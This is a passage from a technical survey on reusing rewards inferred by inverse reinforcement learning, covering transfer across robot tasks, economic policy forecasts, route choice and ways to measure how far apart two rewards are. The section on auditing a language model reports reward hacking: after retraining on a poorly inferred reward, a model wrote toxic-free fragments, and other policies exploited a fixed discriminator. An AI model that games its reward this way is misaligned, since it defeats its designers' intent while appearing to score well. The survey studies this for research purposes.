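| Ants that can't use leg 0 | Ant that can use only leg 0 | 169 | 131 | 150 | 152 | 1,655 |

The first two rows change only the dynamics, and their results also depend on having more than one source. A reward learned only from the cheetah with a disabled rear leg scored 4,867 in that task but 533 when the front leg was disabled instead. With both legs working, it scored 3,159, while the reward learned from both sources scored 5,835.

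In the scratching task, Gui and Doshi supplied the goal themselves by giving every method a fixed bonus for reaching the itch, because nothing in the feeding demonstrations shows where the robot should scratch. Without the bonus, TraIRL scored −20.1, slightly worse than I2L. TraIRL's inferred reward still seems to have helped the robot approach the person, since TraIRL did better than the other methods with the same bonus. But Gui and Doshi didn't test the bonus alone, so TraIRL may have done better only because the other methods' rewards hindered the robot.

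The last row is a failure that Gui and Doshi set up deliberately. They attribute it to the difference between the abstract states in the target task and those in the source tasks. When they changed one number in the ant's state at a time, the torso's forward speed affected the abstract state most. But a reward that depended on speed alone should have worked for an ant with any set of legs, so this one probably also rewarded something about how the source ants moved. A single demonstration from the target task raised the score to 1,397.

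Gui and Doshi also transferred a reward from the ant to the healthy cheetah, which required a new encoder. They trained it on one cheetah demonstration and added a check on the mapping, in which the learner encodes a cheetah state, decodes the result as an ant state and encodes that again. The first and second abstract states should match. The resulting policy scored 5,379, or 84% of the expert's score. A version without cheetah demonstrations scored 4,822, but the experimenters had specified high forward speed as its goal, which is most of what a reward for running has to specify.

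Someone applying TraIRL would also have to choose its settings, such as the strength of a penalty on the discriminator, without knowing the target's true reward. With the penalty strength set to 1, TraIRL did slightly better in both cheetah source tasks than at 10, the value Gui and Doshi used. But in the target task, it scored 3,228 at 1 and 5,835 at 10. Someone choosing between these values based on source-task scores would therefore have picked the worse one for the target task.

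Their theorem doesn't solve this problem. It defines a reward as transferable if the abstract states the learner visits in the source task have a similar distribution to those the best policy visits in the target task. The theorem doesn't cover the policy that the learner trains in the target task, so it doesn't limit the transfer loss.

### New combinations of dynamics and goals

In *ConTraIRL*, Gui, Doshi and Banerjee (2026) tested transfer to a task whose dynamics and goal each appeared in the source tasks, but never in the same one. A hospital would face this problem if it had records of medicine deliveries on slippery floors and laundry rounds on dry floors, and wanted a robot to do laundry rounds on slippery floors.

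Their method uses two encoders. The dynamics encoder learns to give similar codes to expert states with the same dynamics, whatever the goal. The goal encoder does the reverse. Both also use labels for the phase of the task, such as standing, walking or running, which the environment supplies. In each phase, the reward for a state is

$$\hat R(s) = \Phi_d(s)\cdot z_d + \Phi_g(s)\cdot z_g$$

where $\Phi_d(s)$ and $\Phi_g(s)$ are the state's two codes. $z_d$ is the average dynamics code of experts who faced the target's dynamics, and $z_g$ is the average goal code of experts who had its goal. The robot doing laundry rounds on a slippery floor would get more reward for resembling both earlier groups.

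The method assumes that some policy can resemble both groups at once, which would be impossible if every robot on slippery floors drove slowly and every laundry robot drove fast.

When the goal stayed the same, TraIRL reached 96–98% of the expert's return on four simulated robots. When goals varied too, TraIRL fell to 50–57%, while ConTraIRL reached 93–97%. Using one encoder instead of two reduced ConTraIRL's score to 27% for the ant and just under 60% for two other robots, which suggests that separating dynamics from goals matters.

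However, the learner also saw a random 20% of the states from one expert demonstration in the target, which would be 200 states in a run of 1,000 steps. The next table shows the cheetah's return as a share of the expert's when the learner saw fewer of these states. It includes successor feature matching (SFM), which imitates the features an expert accumulates instead of learning an explicit reward.

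| Target states shown to the learner | 20% | 10% | 5% | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TraIRL | 55% | 5% | 4% | 5% |
| SFM | 90% | 31% | 5% | 6% |
| ConTraIRL | 95% | 53% | 27% | 4% |

Every method failed without target states. With 20% of the target states, SFM performed almost as well as ConTraIRL without inferring a reward. ConTraIRL had a larger advantage in simulations of a robot helping a person to eat, drink or scratch an itch among unfamiliar arrangements of obstacles. ConTraIRL succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 31% for SFM and 4% for TraIRL.

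### A shared part and a part for the new task

In *Generalize and Guide* (Liu and Zhang, 2026), the learner sees a few full demonstrations of the target task and can practise it. In one task, a robot arm has to open a drawer while the positions of the arm, the table and distracting objects change. The learner gets five demonstrations of this task, plus 200 of each of ten other tasks, such as closing a drawer or pressing a button. It can't practise those other tasks.

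Their method, MPG, adds two rewards together:

$$\tilde R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) = d(s_t, a_t) + \lambda\,[\,p(s_t) - p(s_{t+1})\,]$$

The first part, *d*, comes from a discriminator that all the tasks share. Given a demonstration and a move, it estimates the probability that an expert at the demonstrated task made the move. It learns from demonstrations paired with moves from the same task, demonstrations paired with moves from other tasks, and the learner's own moves, which it treats as non-expert.

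The second part, which is specific to the target task, estimates how many steps the learner is from the nearest expert state. This estimate, *p*, is set to zero at the expert states. Training raises *p* everywhere else but penalises any state whose *p* exceeds that of the next state by more than a fixed amount, so *p* settles near the length of the shortest known route back. In their experiments, this amount is 0.001 and λ is 100, so each step closer earns about 0.1. A robot that has knocked a block aside therefore gets some guidance, even if no demonstration shows how to recover.

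Liu and Zhang tested MPG on a maze, block stacking and seven tasks with a robot arm, using between two and 25 target demonstrations. These are the average success rates over the nine tasks:

| Method | Average success |
|---|---|
| MPG | 81.2% |
| Copied policy that takes a demonstration as input | 40.7% |
| Policy copied from the target demonstrations | 37.2% |
| GAIL | 35.9% |
| Adversarial IRL on several tasks | 26.1% |
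| Reward for progress towards the goal | 19.0% |
| Shared discriminator, trained in advance and then fixed | 14.6% |
| SQIL, which rewards only demonstrated moves | 14.4% |
| Meta-IRL, which learns how to infer rewards from related tasks | 11.0% |

MPG beat the best other method on each task by an average of 24.7 percentage points. The only task in which it came second was the maze, where the goal never moved. Some results were uncertain. For example, MPG's success rate for locking a door was 57.6%, with a confidence interval of about 32 percentage points either way.

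Among the other methods, copying did better on average than inferring a reward. Most methods that learned by practice, including MPG, also started from a copied policy and kept imitating the demonstrations during training. MPG's success is therefore due partly to copying. When Liu and Zhang removed the demonstrations of other tasks, performance usually fell to about the level reached with the second part of the reward alone, so the other tasks helped through the discriminator.

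### What the methods share and where they fail

The methods need very different amounts of data from the target task:

| Method | What the tasks must share | Source data | Target data | Limits and failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mendez and colleagues | Reward components | 10 to 100 tasks | 32 or 256 demonstrations | Later tasks made some earlier rewards worse |
| Abdulhai and colleagues | States, dynamics and reward features | Practice with known rewards | Demonstrations of the new goal | Needs relevant practice tasks |
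| Tran and colleagues | States, actions and patterns of choice | Demonstrations by many agents | The new dynamics | Needs varied agents in each state |
| TraIRL (Gui and Doshi) | A goal and similar abstract states | Two or more tasks | Practice only | Failed with one working leg, and needed a bonus for a new goal |
| ConTraIRL (Gui and colleagues) | Each target factor must appear in some source | Labelled demonstrations of several combinations | Practice and some expert states | Failed without expert states from the target |
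| MPG (Liu and Zhang) | States, actions and the same robot | 200 demonstrations of each related task | Practice and 2 to 25 demonstrations | Can't reuse its reward for a new policy |

Adding source tasks doesn't always help. For block stacking, MPG improved when Liu and Zhang increased the number of related tasks from two to four, but not when they increased it to eight. For pulling a lever, extra tasks made little difference. Gui and Doshi warn that an encoder may favour one source task if the sources differ greatly in difficulty. It may also discard details that the new task needs, because it extracts what the old tasks have in common. If the old hospital's robots never had to distinguish sleeping patients from empty beds, an encoder trained on their records might represent both the same way.

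### The right reward or a useful training signal

Abdulhai and colleagues measured the error in the predicted reward as well as the policy's performance, because a policy can do well in a target task even if it learned from the wrong reward. Mendez and colleagues also compared their learned rewards with the true ones, after putting both on the same scale. These two studies give the most direct evidence that sharing knowledge between tasks can bring an inferred reward closer to the true one, but both used demonstrations from the new task.

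MPG gives much weaker evidence of this kind. If the discount factor is 1 and *p* stays fixed, the second part of its reward is potential shaping, so it helps the robot find a good policy without changing which policy is best. The discriminator keeps changing as the policy learns, and Liu and Zhang acknowledge that their reward can't train a new policy from scratch. In their comparison, policies trained with a fixed discriminator had an average success rate of only 14.6%, which they attribute to policies learning to exploit the discriminator's mistakes.

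ConTraIRL's reward also changes while the learner practises the target task. It takes the dynamics as an input, so the same state can earn a different reward on a slippery floor than on a dry one, although the true reward in the paper's problem depends only on the state. ConTraIRL's reward measures how closely a robot resembles earlier experts, which may be enough to train the robot but doesn't show what those experts wanted.

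TraIRL passes a stricter test because it fixes the reward before training a new policy. Its results with cheetahs and ants show that a learner can reuse such a reward when the goal stays the same, but its failure with one working leg shows that success in one target doesn't guarantee success in the next. A hospital training a robot for only one new building might accept that risk. It would have more trouble checking its engineers' priorities against a TraIRL reward, because the 16 numbers in an abstract state are unlabelled and need not correspond to minutes or wet metres.

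## Evidence from recorded human decisions and from language models

Nobody knows the true reward of a family deciding whether to keep a child at school or a driver choosing a road, so researchers cannot calculate the transfer loss as they did in the simulations. Instead, they can either test how well a reward inferred from people predicts what people do in new conditions, or train a system on that reward and observe how the system behaves.

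The most informative tests of an inferred reward use changed conditions in which copying the old policy would go wrong. A good fit to the old behaviour isn't enough, since some reward always fits. Predicting unseen decisions made under the old conditions is a harder test, but a copied policy can pass it too.

### Counterfactual prediction in economics

Economists face this problem when a proposed policy has no close precedent. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had hardly varied, so past records contained little evidence of what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) therefore estimated what people wanted from their cars under the existing tax, then changed the tax in their model to predict how people would buy, keep and trade cars. The model predicted that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one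 on petrol would leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue from cars and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

Economists call this a counterfactual prediction. It is like planning the robot's route in a new building with the old weights. A copied policy corresponds to what economists call a reduced-form model, which only summarises past behaviour. Such a model can predict the effect of a new tax rate if the rate has varied enough in the past, but in Denmark the rate had not varied enough.

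The Danish results are forecasts, so they don't show how accurate the method is until someone compares them with what happened.

### Mexican school subsidies

In 1998, Mexico's PROGRESA programme began paying poor rural families in 320 randomly chosen villages if their children attended school regularly. Another 186 villages served as a control group. Monthly payments rose from 70 pesos for a child in the third grade to 255 for a girl in the ninth. In *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, Todd and Wolpin (2003) estimated parents' preferences using only families who had not yet received any payments, then predicted how the payments would change attendance.

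In Todd and Wolpin's model, a couple decides each year whether to have another child, and whether each child goes to school, works or stays at home. The reward depends on the family's consumption, the number of children, and the children's schooling and leisure. No family in the data had received money for sending a child to school, so the records contained no direct evidence of how parents would respond to such payments. But a child at school gives up wages, and those wages varied with the child's age and sex and the village's distance from a city. By comparing families whose children could earn different amounts, Todd and Wolpin could estimate how strongly money affected the decision to send a child to school.

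The table shows attendance among children aged 12 to 15 in 1998.

| | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| Observed without payments | 66.5% | 72.5% |
| Predicted with payments | 74.9% | 77.1% |
| Observed with payments | 74.4% | 76.3% |

Copying the old behaviour would have predicted roughly the rates in the first row, which are 7.9 points too low for girls and 3.8 points too low for boys. The model's predictions were off by less than one point for both.

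This match is partly luck. The model's predictions of attendance in the villages without payments were too low, at 61.8% for girls and 68.8% for boys. Its predictions with payments came close to the right level partly because it predicted a large effect, 11 or 12 points for both sexes. The experimental estimates are 7.9 to 11.5 points for girls and 3.1 to 6.8 for boys, depending on whether the comparison is between villages, between years or both.

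Todd and Wolpin calculated the predicted effect differently, by subtracting observed attendance without payments from predicted attendance with them. This gives 6.4 to 10.1 points for girls, which agrees fairly well with the experiment, and 7.7 to 10.8 for boys, which is still too high. A forecast of no effect would have been closer than this to the lowest experimental estimate for boys. The model did worst for children aged 13 to 15 who had finished primary school but fallen behind, overpredicting attendance by 7.2 points for girls and 8.4 for boys.

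However, the experimental estimates are also imprecise. The comparison between villages covers 223 girls with payments and 176 without, so the 7.9-point difference has a margin of error of about nine points either way, even if each girl's attendance was independent of the others'. Todd and Wolpin restricted their study to landless households. When they included families with land, the measured effects for boys were larger and similar to those for girls, so the mismatch for boys may be partly due to chance. The published version, by Wolpin and Todd (2006), again concludes that the predictions track the experimental results.

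Errors also grew when the model predicted further ahead. Todd and Wolpin simulated each couple's decisions from the wedding onwards, without payments, and compared the results with the survey. Predicted attendance for children aged 12 to 15 was 6 to 10 percentage points too low, whereas predictions one year ahead were off by at most 5.

The main benefit of inferring preferences is that the model can compare programmes nobody has tried. For example, it predicts that paying only for grades six to nine, at 1.43 times the original rates, would cost about the same per family and increase the gain in schooling by about a quarter. The experiment tested only the payments Mexico made, so this prediction depends on the model's assumptions being right, including the assumption that a peso of subsidy affects parents in the same way as a peso of a child's wages. Todd and Wolpin could not relax that assumption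 without using data from families who had received the subsidy.

### What a successful forecast tests

The effect of a bonus is easier to predict than the effect of a new building. Suppose the hospital gives its robot a bonus of 2 for taking the short route in task A, where it took the dry route on 90% of trips. At a temperature of 1, every pair of weights that fits the old trips gives the dry route an advantage of 2.197. The bonus reduces that advantage to 0.197, so every pair predicts that the dry route's share will fall to 55%. For the new building, the same pairs gave predictions as far apart as 22% and 94%.

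Adding the same payment to two rewards that differ only by potential shaping leaves their difference unchanged, so they still predict the same behaviour as long as the dynamics stay the same. Rawat and Rust cite proofs that some counterfactual predictions hold for every reward in the feasible set.

The Mexican experiment mainly changed what families received for sending a child to school. It therefore tested whether Todd and Wolpin had correctly estimated how much money matters, and whether parents decide roughly as the model assumes. But it provided little evidence about the ambiguity in the lift example, because two rewards that differ only by shaping would have led to the same forecast. Such a success is good evidence for reusing a reward when only payments change, but weaker evidence for reusing it when actions have new consequences.

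### Other forecasts checked against behaviour

Checks like this have been rare. According to Todd and Wolpin (2023), Wise used the same approach in 1985, fitting a model of housing demand to the control group of a rent-subsidy experiment and then forecasting what the subsidised families would do. Todd and Wolpin know of no other researchers who used it until their own study of Mexico.

A change in the rules can take the place of an experiment. Todd and Wolpin's 2003 paper describes a firm that offered older workers a bonus to retire in 1982. Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise used data from before the offer to forecast how many workers would leave. A model that inferred the workers' preferences predicted this better than a purely statistical one.

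Inferring preferences doesn't always give better forecasts. Keane and Wolpin estimated the career preferences of American men aged 16 to 26, then forecast their occupations at later ages. Their model predicted white-collar employment better than a model without preferences, but blue-collar employment worse.

Rawat and Rust report that Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026) estimated the preferences of readers of serialised fiction from the control group of a field experiment, then accurately predicted how behaviour changed in the treatment group.

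### Route choice

Drivers' route choices resemble the hospital robot's problem more closely, and there are far more records of them. Ziebart and colleagues applied maximum-entropy IRL to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh in 2008, and Rawat and Rust report an accuracy of nearly 80% on held-out routes, which were new trips in the same city.

Google later applied IRL to roads worldwide. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), Barnes and colleagues dealt with hundreds of millions of states, far too many for the standard maximum-entropy method. They compressed the road network, divided the computation by area, and developed an algorithm called Receding Horizon Inverse Planning. A planner that always takes the best route needs less computation than one that allows for drivers' randomness, but it is less robust. Adjusting the algorithm's planning horizon lets researchers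 trade speed against accuracy. The resulting policy improved route quality by 16% to 24% worldwide.

This is strong evidence that IRL can produce useful rewards from ordinary people's decisions. But the demonstrations and the evaluation both covered the whole world, so the result applies to new trips on a map already used in training. It doesn't show how well preferences inferred in one city would work in another.

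The model's size is a reason to doubt that its learned rewards would carry over to a city that supplied no trips. According to Rawat and Rust, it has 360 million parameters learned from 110 million trips, or more than three parameters per trip. A large share of them may describe particular stretches of road instead of general preferences about time, distance or hills, and those parameters would be useless in a new city.

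Later work has a similar limit. In 2023, Zhao and Liang applied adversarial IRL to taxi routes in Shanghai. Rawat and Rust say this worked because each turn on a road network leads to a predictable place and because the aim was to match observed routes, not to predict what drivers would do in changed conditions. Liang and colleagues (2025) then fitted a simpler choice model to the learned policy, which makes its preferences easier for people to read and check but doesn't test them in a new place.

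Research on automated driving has come closer to testing transfer. Rawat and Rust cite a 2024 study by Zhuang and colleagues in which rewards learned by IRL guided vehicles well in scenarios absent from training. For route choice, a closed bridge or a new motorway would be a good test, because drivers would have to find new routes while their priorities probably stayed the same.

### Learning how agents weigh their values

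People often explain their choices in broader terms than minutes or metres, such as comfort or sustainability. To reuse priorities like these, a learner has to know what each value means in practice and how much each person cares about it. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer the two separately:

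1. For each value, the learner sees pairs of trajectories with a score for how much better one serves that value than the other. It uses these scores to learn a separate reward for each value.
2. The learner then watches an agent act and uses maximum-entropy IRL to find the weight that the agent gives to each of those rewards.

The first step uses comparisons because choices alone give too little information about the options an agent rejects. That information matters if the agent's favourite option is unavailable in a new task.

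Someone who reuses the weights must also reuse the rewards they apply to, on the same scales. In one of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' examples, a driver cares twice as much about efficiency as about sustainability. The city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, while the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. The weighted totals are −5.6 for the city and −5.4 for the motorway, so the driver takes the motorway. If fuel were measured in units that halved the sustainability scores, the same weights would give −4.6 for the city and −4.8 for the motorway, and the driver would take the city route.

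The experiments used two simulated environments. The first has 1,200 states and seven actions. In it, firefighters fight a fire in a tall building and weigh professional practice against saving as many lives as possible. The second is based on part of Shanghai's road network, with 714 road segments, and its drivers weigh fuel use, travel time and comfort. These three are correlated, which makes the drivers' weights harder to separate. The hospital would have a similar problem if its dry routes were always the slow ones.

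The clearest results concern how much data the first step needs. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that if a value's reward is a weighted sum of *p* known features, exact comparisons among *p* + 1 well-chosen trajectories are enough to identify it. They add that a learner will need considerably more data in practice, because nobody knows in advance which trajectories to choose or whether the reward has that form.

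This study shows how a learner could represent people's values, but it isn't evidence about people. The simulated agents follow the model's assumptions, so they all understand each value the same way and trade one value for another at a fixed rate. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues leave it to later work to test how well human decisions fit this model.

### A language model as the expert

The earlier decision-maker can also be a language model, which generates text in response to a prompt. Developers usually train such a model on a reward, but the trained model may not behave as they intended. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) uses Bayesian IRL to infer a reward from the text a trained model writes.

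They treat writing as an MDP with a single step, where the prompt is the state and the whole continuation is the action. There are no later states, so the ambiguity about dynamics disappears. But as with the robot in task A, the data may still leave some combinations of weights undetermined.

To create an expert, they took a baseline model and trained it to write less toxic text, with an automatic toxicity classifier supplying the reward. The experimenters therefore know the reward used in training, as they would in a simulation. Their method has three stages:

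1. **Infer a distribution over rewards.** The baseline and the expert continue the same prompts, in about 20 tokens (words or parts of words). The inferred reward is a weighted sum of the numbers with which a language model represents a text internally. Weights become more probable if they give the expert's continuation a higher reward than the baseline's.
2. **Check how far to trust it.** The learner receives the data in five batches and updates the distribution after each one. The auditors measure how much the distribution narrows, and whether the learner is more uncertain about unusual texts.
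3. **Retrain the baseline on the average inferred reward.** The auditors compare the result with a model trained directly on the toxicity classifier.

Bou and colleagues applied the method to models with between 70 million and 8 billion parameters, using a public set of 99,000 prompts for studying toxicity. They also tested it on helpfulness, with a different data set and a reward model that scores helpfulness. The table gives the results for the two Llama models used in both tasks. The first measure is how often the inferred reward ranks the expert's continuation above the baseline's. The second is the chance that it ranks a random good text above a random bad one, where the original reward determines which texts count as good or bad. Guessing would score 50% on both.

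| Task and model | Expert's text ranked higher | Good text ranked above bad |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, 1 billion parameters | 75.2% | 83% |
| Toxicity, 8 billion parameters | 77.3% | 92% |
| Helpfulness, 1 billion parameters | 72.5% | 70% |
| Helpfulness, 8 billion parameters | 72.9% | 70% |

The inferred reward clearly contains information about toxicity, and it contains more with the larger model. It contains less information about helpfulness, and the larger model made almost no difference to that.

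### Narrower distributions and unusual texts

In the second stage, the distribution over rewards narrowed with every batch. Bou and colleagues take this as evidence that the ambiguity is shrinking, and suggest that widening would indicate conflicting data. However, in their choice model, a fully fitted update cannot widen the distribution, even when the new comparisons contradict the old ones, so an analyst who has misunderstood the expert would also become more certain.

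They also found that learning in five batches gave a far narrower distribution than learning in one, although the single batch ranked slightly more pairs correctly (76.0% against 75.2%). In exact Bayesian inference, dividing the same data into batches does not change the final distribution. The gap must therefore come from a difference in the amount of data or from the approximation they used to make the calculation feasible.

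The tests on unusual texts are more useful. Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and compared how well different measures identified the affected continuations. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, uncertainty about the reward scored 0.86 to 0.88, the average inferred reward 0.63 to 0.71, and the toxicity classifier at most 0.58. An auditor could treat high uncertainty as a warning that a text is unlike those used to infer the reward.

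Uncertainty also correlated strongly (0.989) with a text's distance from the training data, but much of this correlation follows from the form of the reward. When a reward is a weighted sum of features with uncertain weights, more extreme feature values always make the reward more uncertain.

This warning would miss a shortcut that is present throughout the data. If the expert's training had also made its continuations blander, whether or not the baseline's were toxic, the inferred reward might favour bland text. The learner would be confident about that reward because bland text was common in the comparisons. The nurses' ban on wet floors caused the same kind of error.

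### Retraining on the inferred reward

The third stage tests the inferred reward by retraining the model to maximise it. When Bou and colleagues used the reward inferred from the first batch alone, the model avoided toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". This is reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. From the second batch onwards, the continuations were fluent and toxicity on new prompts fell about as much as it did with the original classifier.

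The retraining uses only the average of the distribution, so the improvement must come from a better average, not from lower uncertainty. The first batch's failure also shows why optimisation is a more demanding test than ranking. Ranking covers only texts that the baseline and the expert wrote, but a model trained on the reward can move towards texts that neither would write.

Retraining tested the inferred reward on new prompts within the same task. It started from the same baseline model and used the same kind of prompt as the inference, much as Google's evaluation used new trips on familiar roads. Bou and colleagues describe the framework as generalising to helpfulness, but they reused only the method. They inferred a new reward for helpfulness from new comparisons and report no retraining with it. They also acknowledge that a weighted sum of fixed features may be too simple for complex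 behaviour, and that their results may not extend beyond small and medium-sized models.

Because the toxicity reward scores text, an auditor could try it in a new task, such as scoring a different model's writing or full answers in a conversation, as long as they kept the system that converts text into features. If retraining a model with this reward made its answers less toxic while keeping them fluent and relevant, that would suggest the reward had captured something about toxicity in general, and not only the difference between one baseline and one expert.

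## Comparing the inferred reward with the current one and revising it

Suppose the engineers give the new robot weights of 1 for each minute and 0.2 for each wet metre. The weights inferred from the old robot's trips in tasks A and B are about 0.645 for each minute and 0.597 for each wet metre. Subtracting the current weights from the inferred ones gives −0.355 for minutes and +0.397 for wet metres, which seems to mean the engineers should lower the penalty on time and raise the one on wet floor.

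But only the ratio of the weights affects the robot's route. Dividing each pair by its weight on minutes gives (1, 0.2) and (1, 0.93). A wet metre used to be as bad as 0.93 minutes and is now as bad as 0.2 minutes. The comparison gives no separate finding about time. The subtraction also depends on the temperature, which the analyst assumed to be 1. At a temperature of 2, the inferred weights would be 1.29 and 1.19, and the same subtraction would suggest raising both penalties.

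A small difference between two rewards can also be misleading, as Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) explain in *STARC*. Multiplying a reward by 0.001 and by −0.001 produces two rewards that are nearly identical numerically but rank all policies in opposite orders.

### Other differences that may not matter

Potential shaping causes the same problem. In the lift example, the shaped reward was 10 lower for taking the lift and 10 higher for leaving the lobby. Those are the largest differences an analyst would find by subtraction, yet they did not change the robot's behaviour in the old building.

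Correlated features can also make the weights of two rewards differ without changing any route. Suppose the robot passes one junction a minute in every building, and the engineers split their time penalty into 0.5 per minute and 0.5 per junction. Their reward is still equivalent to (1, 0.2). But an analyst who compared only the weights on minutes would find 0.5 in the engineers' reward and 0.645 in the inferred one, and might conclude that the engineers had undervalued time.

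Logs from task A alone don't determine either weight. The inferred weights could be (0, 0.27), (1, 0.77) or (2, 1.27), so their difference from the current weights depends on which pair the method returns. Comparing predicted choices is safer, and here it reveals a real conflict. The current weights predict that the robot takes the dry route on 8% of trips in A, but it took that route on 90% of the logged trips.

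The ratio needs a margin of error too. With 100 independent trips in each building, the standard error of the 0.93 is about 0.09, so the gap between 0.93 and 0.2 is unlikely to be due to chance. With ten trips in each, the standard error would be about 0.3.

### Distances between rewards

With only two weights, an analyst can rescale them by hand. For a reward with thousands of entries, researchers have designed distances that remove the harmless differences first. Most of them have the form

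$$d(R_1,R_2) = \left\lVert \frac{c(R_1)}{\lVert c(R_1)\rVert} - \frac{c(R_2)}{\lVert c(R_2)\rVert} \right\rVert$$

The function *c* converts each reward to a standard version, so rewards that differ only by shaping become identical. Dividing the result by its norm removes differences in scale. With the Euclidean norm, the distance between two rewards ranges from 0 to 2.

In one of Skalse and colleagues' versions, the analyst chooses any policy, such as acting at random, and replaces each action's reward with the action's advantage. An action's advantage is how much better it is to take that action once and then follow the policy than to follow the policy from the start. The table applies this to the lift example, with a policy that chooses the ramp or the lift at random.

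| Move | True reward | Its advantage | Shaped reward | Its advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old building, ramp | −5 | +1 | −5 | +1 |
| Old building, lift | −3 | −1 | −13 | −1 |
| Old building, corridor from the lobby | −4 | 0 | +6 | 0 |
| New building, ramp | −5 | −1 | −5 | +4 |
| New building, lift | −3 | +1 | −13 | −4 |

In the old building, the advantages match and the distance is 0. In the new one, where the lift opens onto the ward, the advantages are exact opposites after rescaling and the distance is 2. The hospital should therefore calculate the distance using the target's dynamics, as Skalse and colleagues recommend when a reward will be used somewhere other than where it was learned.

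*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) presents an earlier distance, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which ignores the dynamics. Raising the potential of the lobby by 10 lowers the reward for every move out of the lobby by 10, so the average reward for leaving the lobby reveals the shaping. EPIC cancels the shaping using such averages, taken over moves to randomly chosen places. It then halves the distance in the formula, so its scale runs from 0 to 1.

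EPIC doesn't depend on the dynamics, so a small EPIC distance limits the transfer loss even in a building nobody has seen. But the limit is very loose. It is proportional to *K*, which reflects how well the analyst's sample covers the two optimal policies' moves. With 100 states, four actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and a uniform sample, the guaranteed value of *K* is 40,000, so the distance would have to be only a few millionths for the limit to rule anything out.

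EPIC also requires rewards for moves that can't happen. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. No training data covers such a move, so the learned reward's value for it is arbitrary. Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) averages over moves that are possible, or nearly possible, under a model of the environment.

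Both distances have been tested on learned rewards. In a task where an agent dodges bouncing balls, one learned reward produced a policy at least as good as the one trained on the true reward. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.69, while its DARD distance was 0.03. In a robot arm task, the policy from one learned reward scored 82 and the policy from another scored 33. EPIC put the worse reward slightly closer to the true reward, at 0.165 compared with 0.182 for the better one. DARD ranked them correctly but by a small margin, with the worse reward at 0.064 and the better one at 0.050. A small distance on its own is therefore weak evidence that a reward is safe to use.

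EPIC and DARD remove shaping but not S′-redistribution. Skalse and colleagues proposed STARC, a family of distances that removes both. They proved that a STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and that it gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss. In their tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random MDPs, the loss from optimising the wrong reward had a correlation of 0.778 with EPIC, 0.782 with DARD and 0.856 with the STARC distance that used the same norm.

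In larger tasks, analysts have to estimate these distances from samples, and noise makes the estimates too large. In Skalse and colleagues' robot-arm test, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90, when it should have been 0. The estimated distance from the true reward was 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward. These estimates rank the rewards correctly, but someone who saw only the 0.90 might think the two rewards seriously disagreed. The hospital could guard against this by also measuring the distance from the current reward to a shaped copy of itself.

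Sparse logs make the estimates worse. In a grid of 100 squares, an agent that can only step to a neighbouring square makes fewer than 400 of the 10,000 or more conceivable moves. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, designed a distance called SRRD for such cases and tested it on rewards inferred by IRL. They inferred many rewards for each of several agents, using separate batches of the agent's behaviour, and had a program guess which agent a reward came from by finding the rewards closest to it. With adversarial IRL, SRRD's accuracy ranged from 56% to 94% across six domains, 2 to 15 percentage points better than a comparison that ignored differences in scale but not in shaping.

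The mistakes in that test show that two rewards inferred from the same agent can be further apart than rewards inferred from different agents. The hospital can check for this by dividing the old robot's logs in half and inferring a reward from each half. If these two rewards are as far from each other as they are from the current reward, the logs provide no evidence that the old robot's reward differs from the current one.

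### Comparing the policies instead

A simpler check is to plan with each reward in the target task and see where the policies differ. This ignores any difference between the rewards that doesn't matter in that task. The robot would take the short route under the current reward and the dry route under the inferred one. Switching to the dry route would waste five minutes a trip under the current reward. Under the inferred reward, the short route is equivalent to 14.3 minutes and the dry route to 12, so staying with the short route would waste 2.3 minutes a trip.

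Staff can understand a result like this without knowing what a weight is, but it covers only the building in which the analyst ran the planner. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers A, then B, then C, and an agent that has learned the order A, C, B. The agent seems to have learned correctly until A becomes unreachable and it goes to C instead of B. They also describe two rewards for a grid with a cliff. Both have the same best policy if the agent never slips, but if it might slip, only one makes a detour away from the edge worthwhile. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27.

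In a large task, two policies may also differ because the training algorithm failed on one of the rewards. For the hospital robot, a planner can find the best route exactly, so comparing policies is the better place to start. A reward distance is more useful for finding differences between the rewards that don't show up in the present building.

### What a remaining gap can mean

Once the harmless differences are gone, any remaining gap between the two rewards could mean that the current reward is mistaken, that the two tasks call for different rewards, or that the inference went wrong. The figures of 0.2 and 0.93 are compatible with all three explanations.

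The inference went wrong in the example of the nurses' ban, where the old robot's true weights were the same as the current ones. An engineer who changed the current reward to match the inferred one would have made a good reward worse.

Inference can also fail when nothing about the expert is hidden. Gleave and colleagues used adversarial IRL to infer rewards from a simulated expert in a maze, then trained new policies on those rewards.

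| Reward | EPIC distance from the true reward | Return in the original maze | Return with the wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.07 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial IRL, reward on states | 0.57 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial IRL, reward on states and actions | 0.78 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The policies that adversarial IRL trained alongside its rewards did well in the original maze, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1. An analyst who judged the inference by those policies would have trusted the rewards and blamed the current reward for a gap that the inference had caused. Training a new policy on the inferred reward in the source task, as Ni and colleagues did, would have revealed the faulty inference.

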